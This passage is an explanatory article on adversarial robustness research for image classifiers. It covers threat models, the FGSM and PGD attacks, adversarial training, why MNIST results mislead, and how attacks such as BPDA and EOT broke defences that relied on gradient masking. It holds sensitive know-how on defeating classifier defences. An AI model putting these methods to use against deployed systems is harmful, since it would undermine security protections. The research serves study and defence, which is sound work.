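# Overfitting and benchmark datasets in adversarial robustness research: what MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results show

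## How is the robustness of an image classifier measured?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs even when someone has deliberately altered its input to cause a mistake. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Since about 2017, most claims that a classifier is robust have rested on three public collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). These collections serve as benchmarks. Researchers train their classifiers on the same training images, test them on the same test images and compare the scores. These scores can be misleading because of overfitting. A network overfits when it matches its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. A research field can also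 overfit, if researchers tune their methods for years to one test set or one attack and the gains don't carry over to others.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. Random noise was much less damaging. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a model on many noisy copies of an image is therefore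 a poor way to estimate how it would handle the worst copy an attacker could build.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Without one, no experiment could refute the claim, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). On the three benchmarks, the attacker usually wants any wrong label; a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights. This white-box setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights and works from the network's outputs or from a substitute network.

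Usually, the attacker may add a perturbation δ to the image x, with one number in δ for each pixel value, as long as the size of δ is at most a radius ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 size, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The set of all perturbations within the radius is called a "ball", although the ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

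The choice of distance measure strongly affects which changes an attacker can make. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker change every one of them by up to that amount. Changing them all by the full amount gives a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance of 1.74, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. That ℓ2 limit does, however, let the attacker change a single value by half of its full range, far more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

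Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A stable classifier can still be inaccurate. For example, a network that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is perfectly stable but scores 10% on both measures.

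Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a network of useful size exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have been too weak. The robust accuracy reported in a paper is therefore accuracy under a specific attack, and an upper bound on the true figure.

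A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows how loose the bound can be. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 60. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack, 70% under the second, and 40% under both combined. AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines a fixed set of four attacks in this way. Certificates are mathematical proofs that no adversarial example exists within the radius. They give lower bounds on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues found these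 bounds often far too pessimistic and left them out of the leaderboard.

The worst errors in measuring robustness come from gradient masking, where a defence makes the network's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested.

### How an attack searches

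Most attacks use gradients of a loss function, as training does. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with correct label y. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. These attacks hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

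The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained its success by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. With 3,072 values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum changes by 0.96, although each value moves by only about 0.031. These small changes add up because they all change the sum in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel.

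For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so FGSM's single large step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. FGSM's inventors meant it as a demonstration, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ version, with step size α, the perturbation after step t + 1 is

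$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

where "clip" cuts any entry that has gone past ε or −ε back to the limit. This cutting back is the projection in the name.

For example, a colour value stored as 100 in a CIFAR-10 image gives x = 100/255. With ε = 8/255, the attack may move it anywhere between 92/255 and 108/255. If earlier steps have brought it to 107/255, then δ = 7/255. With a step size of α = 2/255, a positive gradient raises δ to 9/255, which is clipped to the limit of 8/255, so the value becomes 108/255. A negative gradient lowers δ to 5/255, and the value becomes 105/255. The step depends only on the gradient's sign. A second clip keeps the value between 0 and 1 so that the image remains valid, which means a stored value of 250 can rise by at most 5.

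PGD usually begins at a random point in the ball, and an attacker can restart it from many such points and keep the best result. The attack can still miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment supports this for the networks they examined. It does not rule out a rare higher peak, as they acknowledged, and it does not show that PGD would be reliable against a later defence that distorts its gradients.

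### Adversarial training

The defence that most benchmark results build on is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images, which lowers their average loss. In practice, each round runs PGD against the current network on a batch of training images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a low loss would guarantee robustness on the training images. PGD solves it only approximately, so the loss can be low even when a stronger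 attack would succeed.

Adversarial training is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at a large radius, the networks learned to correctly classify the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training needs more computation and more capacity (the range of functions a network can represent) than ordinary training, and both needs shaped the choice of benchmarks and networks. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted a single class for every input, although the same networks learned the ordinary task well. Their large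 CIFAR-10 network also lost accuracy on clean images, reaching 87.3% compared with 95.2% under ordinary training.

### Three datasets, three radii

MNIST consists of greyscale images of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). In this literature, "ImageNet" means the thousand-class subset from the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its photographs vary in size, and researchers commonly scale and crop them to 224×224 pixels.

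| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28×28, greyscale | 32×32, colour | usually 224×224, colour |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 (validation set) |
| Customary ℓ∞ radius | 0.3 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |
| Same radius in 255ths | 76.5 | 8 | 4 |

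With pixel values on a common scale, the MNIST attacker is allowed to change each value almost ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker and nineteen times as much as the ImageNet attacker, so a robust accuracy of 50% on one dataset is not comparable to 50% on another.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified a large radius for MNIST, 0.25, by pointing out that its pixels are essentially binary, ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues raised the radius to 0.3. At that radius, an attacker can raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a fully inked one to no less than 0.7, so the digit remains visible. Above 0.5 the task is meaningless, because the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point in criticizing an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

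The radius used for photographs is more a matter of habit. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and required only that the permitted changes capture perceptual similarity. Later papers kept the number so that their results would be comparable. Early ImageNet work had no fixed value. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM with a change equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, while the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports experiments with radii from 2 to 32. By 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and the RobustBench leaderboard both used 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues describe their radii as thresholds from the existing literature, small enough that the true label should stay the same. A fair test has to meet that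 condition, but the condition gives no reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255, and real attackers don't have to stay within any of these limits.

### The reference networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. The usual design for MNIST is based on LeNet, a family of digit-recognition networks from AT&T Bell Laboratories whose best-known version dates from 1998. Mądry and colleagues used a version with two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters and the second with 64. Each convolutional layer is followed by a step that halves the height and width of its maps, and the last of these steps is followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

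CIFAR-10 and ImageNet require deeper networks, and deep stacks of plain layers are hard to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which add shortcuts around pairs of layers. Each pair and its shortcut form a block, which takes an input x, computes a correction F(x) and outputs x + F(x). When no correction is useful, the block can pass x on unchanged, and gradients can travel back along the shortcuts. The CIFAR-10 versions ranged from 20 layers and 0.27 million parameters to 110 layers and 1.7 million. A further version with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the 110-layer version.

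In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) made the layers wider instead. WRN-d-k is a wide residual network with d layers and k times the original number of channels. It has three groups of residual blocks, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, and each block has two 3×3 convolutions. With N blocks per group, the depth is 6N + 4, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group, and the groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels.

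The number of parameters in a wide residual network (WRN) grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the width. WRN-40-2 has 2.2 million parameters and WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million. By the same scaling, WRN-70-16, a common choice among later record-holders, has roughly 260 million. Graphics processors also handle a few large operations better than many small ones, which favours wide networks. WRN-40-4 was more accurate than a thin ResNet with 1,001 layers and trained eight times faster. Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network tenfold to gain capacity, which made it nearly the same as a wide residual network, and these networks have been the usual choice for CIFAR-10 defences since.

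Researchers still use small images largely because training on them takes less computation. One pass through the ImageNet training set processes more than 1,200 times as much pixel data as a pass through CIFAR-10, because it covers about 26 times as many images, each with 49 times as many values. Adversarial training multiplies the work again. A group with a few processors could train a defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, change one setting and train it again. *ResNet* (2025) still gives this reason for using CIFAR-10, saying that the dataset is hard enough to show the benefit of deeper networks but needs little enough computation for repeated experiments.

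Researchers also still use the customary radii. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, all at the standard settings. Of these, 118 were for CIFAR-10, with 98 at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 20 at the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Another 38 were for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and 30 were for ImageNet.

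## Why did success on MNIST say so little about robustness?

The strongest early evidence that adversarial training works came from MNIST. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' small LeNet-style network scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% under FGSM at the customary radius of 0.3. They retrained it on digits altered by a 40-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.01, and it then scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. A single 40-step PGD run reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, and the hardest test, 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, reduced it to 89.3%. Their much larger CIFAR-10 network scored only 45.8% under PGD, even though the radius was about a tenth as large.

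The group also invited outsiders to attack the MNIST network. In *mnist challenge* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. The best black-box attack reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and began ranking white-box attacks in November. Their own best entry, 100 PGD steps with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Twelve later submissions improved on it slightly, and the best, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%.

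The MNIST score was therefore close to correct for the stated threat model. It was weak evidence of robustness in general because a network could achieve it by exploiting features of MNIST that photographs lack. Other comparisons of the two datasets also suggest that the images affect robustness. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared networks of three designs and found that those trained on MNIST were more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10 at every stage of training examined, except after the first pass through the data for a 50-layer ResNet, when the two were equal.

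### A threshold that removes the attack

Most MNIST pixels are either blank (0) or fully inked (1), and the grey values lie mainly along the edges of strokes. Suppose a classifier begins by rounding every pixel, so that values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. At a radius of 0.3, the attacker then has little to work with:

| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach | After rounding |
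|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank) | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | always 0 |
| 0.4 (edge of a stroke) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1, as the attacker chooses |
| 1 (inked) | 0.7 to 1 | always 1 |

Only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. Rounding removes the attack's changes to all other pixels before the image reaches the network.

The trick fails at a radius of 0.5, where the attacker can turn blank and inked pixels the same grey.

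Rounding each pixel value to 0 or 1 also doesn't work as a defence on photographs, because their pixel values have no empty middle range. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly from 0 to 255, about 6% of them, or 190 of 3,072, would lie within 8 steps of a threshold at the midpoint. An attacker allowed to change each value by 8 steps could flip all of them between 0 and 1. Rounding to two levels would also destroy most of the colour and shading that distinguish a cat from a dog. Finer rounding keeps more detail but adds more thresholds. With 16 levels, nearly every value lies within 8 steps of a threshold, and crossing it moves the rounded value by about 16 steps, twice the change the attacker is allowed to make.

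Nobody built a threshold into the robust MNIST network, but adversarial training produced one. The network is small enough to inspect by eye, and Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did not combine neighbouring pixels at all. It computed

$$\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. The result is zero whenever x is below β/α. A pixel that starts more than ε below that point therefore gives zero whatever the attacker does to it. The first layer passed on three copies of the digit, thresholded at different levels, and the second layer worked from these alone. A second network, trained from different random starting weights, had developed the same structure.

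But thresholding was only part of the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained an ordinary convolutional network on digits whose pixels were rounded to 0 or 1, and rounded the test digits in the same way. They ran many attacks and recorded the smallest successful change to each image. The median ℓ∞ change was 0.34, the same as for Mądry's network and about four times the 0.08 of an undefended one. Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry's network did not do much better than rounding. That is fair for the median, but at 0.3, the customary radius and the one Mądry and colleagues had trained for, their network kept 88% accuracy and the rounding network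 64%. Even so, one line of preprocessing gave an ordinary network most of the accuracy under attack that had made Mądry's network look like a breakthrough.

### The same networks under other distance measures

A threshold stops small changes to many pixels, but it is unlikely to stop large changes to a few. Schott and colleagues tested this with two other limits on the attacker. The first capped the ℓ2 size of the change at 1.5. The second capped the ℓ0 size, which is the number of pixels changed, at 12, but let each pixel change by any amount. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, followed by accuracy at the stated limit. The last two rows show two versions of Schott and colleagues' own defence.

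| Network | ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | ℓ2, limit 1.5 | ℓ0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9; 19% |
| Rounded inputs | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11; 38% |
| Mądry's network | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4; 0% |
| ABS | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22; 78% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36; 82% |

For half of the test digits, changing four of the 784 pixels was enough to fool Mądry's network. Fooling the undefended network took nine, so adversarial training had made things worse by this measure. The learned filters probably explain why, since a pixel that changes from 0 to 1 clears every threshold and the first layer does not average it with its neighbours.

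The ℓ2 result contradicted an earlier measurement by Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD and reported good accuracy for their MNIST network at ℓ2 perturbation sizes as large as 4.5. In Schott's tests at a size of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under an ℓ2 version of PGD but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels and no gradients. This difference is a case of gradient masking, and the thresholds probably caused it too. Below a threshold the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so PGD gets no information about which blank pixels to change.

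Schott's own defence, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), uses ten generative models, each trained on one digit. It searches each model for the output that best fits the image, then chooses the digit whose model fits best. The search tries 8,000 random starting points per model and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. A binary version first rounds each pixel to black or white. Both versions reached 99.0% accuracy on clean digits, and the changes that fooled them often produced images that a person would also find ambiguous.

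Neither version of ABS was best under all three measures. Plain ABS kept only 8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Binary ABS was less accurate than Mądry's network at 0.3 but would have been much more accurate at 0.35, so the ranking depended on a radius chosen largely by custom. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, ABS classified 54% of clean images correctly, far below the 87.3% of Mądry's adversarially trained network. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that using one model per class does not scale well to more classes or harder images.

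### When the attack changes the digit itself

All these scores were calculated on the assumption that a permitted change doesn't alter the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that permitted changes to MNIST images often do alter it. They studied "invariance-based" adversarial examples, in which the change makes people read a different digit while the network wrongly keeps its original prediction.

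Their automated attack needs no access to any network. To turn an 8 into a 3, it takes training images of 3s and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, none of which changes the digit. It then picks a version close to the original 8. The ℓ∞ version of the attack moves each pixel of the 8 towards that 3 by at most ε. The ℓ0 version looks for the few clusters of pixels that matter most, and its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

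Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

People can usually still read a digit after changes within a radius of 0.3, but at 0.4 a careful attacker can nearly always turn it into something else. A network that classifies the altered image as people do will then be marked wrong, because the test still expects the original label. Based on the digits altered by hand, such a network could score at most about 74% at a radius of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Mądry's network scored 88% at 0.3, so it was probably marked correct on some digits that people would have labelled differently. The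 74% is a rough estimate because only 50 digits were altered by hand, but an attacker can almost certainly change most digits at 0.4.

Other researchers had published a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy at a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automated examples at that radius. It gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, agreement with the human labels fell to 12%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even on images for which that label was no longer true.

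The other defences had the same fault. Among the automated examples at 0.3 that changed the human label, an undefended network's output matched the new label on 33%. Plain ABS matched it on 14%, and Mądry's network and Binary ABS on none. At 0.4, Binary ABS matched it on 8%, although its robust accuracy at that radius was 60% by the usual test. The samples are small, since the attack produced only 100 images per radius and only the successful ones count here. Part of the undefended network's lead also comes from the sensitivity that makes it insecure, because a slight change towards a 7 may be enough to make it classify the image as a 7. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with the human labels fell consistently as the training radius increased.

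A network can be this unresponsive and still do well on the test set because MNIST is so narrow. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset rarely contains the in-between shapes that people can still read. This lets networks rely on crude cues, such as Tramèr and colleagues' example of the number of pixels above 0.5. That count is a poor guide to whether a digit outside MNIST is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well and remains predictive under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. When they also rotated and shifted the training digits, high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach and agreement with people improved. Networks trained this way at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same problem in CIFAR-10 defences that aimed for a radius of 32/255, four times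 the usual one.

### Detectors that worked on digits

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had warned about MNIST a month before Mądry's paper, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how the detector worked, and several had seemed to work only because of properties of the MNIST digits.

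One detection method used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial digits contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns, which hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit. Its pixels are almost always exactly 0 in real MNIST images, but typical attacks make them slightly positive. An attacker who avoids changing the last patterns escapes detection. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

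A second method, kernel density estimation, flagged an image as adversarial if it produced unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer compared with training images of the predicted class. On MNIST it caught adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10 the method could not work, because the adversarial version looked more typical of its class than the original image did in 80% of cases. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by raising the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

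Networks trained to detect attacks also performed better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Two such detectors caught at least 98% of adversarial MNIST digits when the attacker ignored them. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of adversarial images meant also rejecting 40% of clean ones. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector succeeded every time, using changes only about 10% larger than when ignoring it.

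One of the ten methods worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It ran the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Against an unaware attacker it caught 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. An informed attacker beat it 98% of the time, but had to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though still too small to see. MNIST results can therefore understate a defence as well as overstate it, although most of the methods that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers never to judge a defence on MNIST alone.

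### What MNIST is still good for

MNIST remains useful for work that requires a small network or simple images, such as formal verification, which produces certificates. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even networks of modest size was often computationally intractable, and the networks that suffice for MNIST are among the smallest in use. The proof of 87% accuracy at a radius of 0.4 had no equivalent on photographs at a similar radius. Such proofs cover only the images checked and guarantee nothing about new ones.

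Small size also helps researchers find errors. Mądry and colleagues discovered the thresholds because they could look at nearly every weight in the network. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii, which they needed to study its side effects. The dataset also allows quick checks on an attack. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, a working attack must reduce any classifier to guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the attack has a fault, and a researcher can find that out on MNIST before running the attack on photographs, which takes far more computation.

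## How did defences report robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that they did not have?

Many defences for photographs, which could not rely on rounding, reported high robust accuracy that later attacks reduced to almost zero. Typically, the designers tested a defence with an attack that follows the network's gradient, but the defence had made that gradient useless. This is called gradient masking, and it can result from saturated outputs, steps without a usable derivative, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Other defences left the gradient intact and looked robust only because the attack stopped too early or optimised the wrong objective.

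### Defensive distillation

Saturated outputs are the easiest cause to follow in numbers. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the temperature to build a defence. They trained a network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for each training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. They then trained a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature, and set its temperature back to 1 for use. They hoped the second network would be smoother, so that small changes to the input would change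 its output only a little. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and attributed the defence's success to this.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attributed the tiny gradients instead to large logits. At T = 100 the formula divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. These logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in a distilled one.

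If there are only two classes and the correct class's logit is higher by m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). This is also the probability the model assigns to the wrong class.

| Lead of the correct class | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks cannot represent the last number, so the computer stores zero. An attack that steps by the sign of the gradient then leaves the input unchanged. This probably explains why *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the one-step FGSM attack.

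The decision boundary lies where the two logits are equal and m = 0. Multiplying both by 100 leaves them equal, so the boundary does not move and the nearest adversarial example is no further away. The loss is now nearly flat until just before the boundary, where it starts to rise steeply.

Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, which does not change the network's predictions. With this and two smaller adjustments, the same kind of attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, up from 0.45%, and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison slightly favours the ordinary one, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced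 three attacks, each for a different distance measure, and all three succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

### Nine defences from one conference

Later designers knew they had to test against strong iterative attacks, but gradient masking reappeared in new forms. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design.

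The thermometer encoding defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the step that jumps with a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to the original image, as JPEG compression does, the attack can treat the derivative as 1. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough to guide the attack over many iterations.

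A second group of defences used randomness. One resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and added a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one combination of size and border may not help an attacker against others. The defence's designers tested it against an attack on a small set of combinations at once and wrote that covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over new random sizes and borders at every step of their attack, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image all ten times it was tested.

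PixelDefend masked the gradient by making the computation very long. It used a generative model to search near the input for a more probable image, then classified that image instead. Its designers thought an attack on the whole system impractical, because a gradient traced back through the entire search would vanish and would take too much computation. The BPDA attack avoids both problems by leaving the search out when it computes the gradient.

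| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven as completely broken, although one of the six, PixelDefend, kept 9% accuracy. They counted the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They attacked it on MNIST because its designers had not claimed that it was secure on CIFAR-10, and it kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients withstood the attacks. Mądry's adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A variant of it kept 15% under about half the usual radius, which was roughly what its designers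 had claimed.

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network less robust (second row of the table). The attack used in training was weak against encoded images, so the network never learned from the harder examples that BPDA finds.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether this better testing had produced better defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and showed that all were less robust than originally claimed.

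They did not reduce all thirteen to zero. Going by their figures, eleven ended up about as easy to fool as the same model without the new method, and two kept some robustness of their own. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | ℓ∞ radius | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
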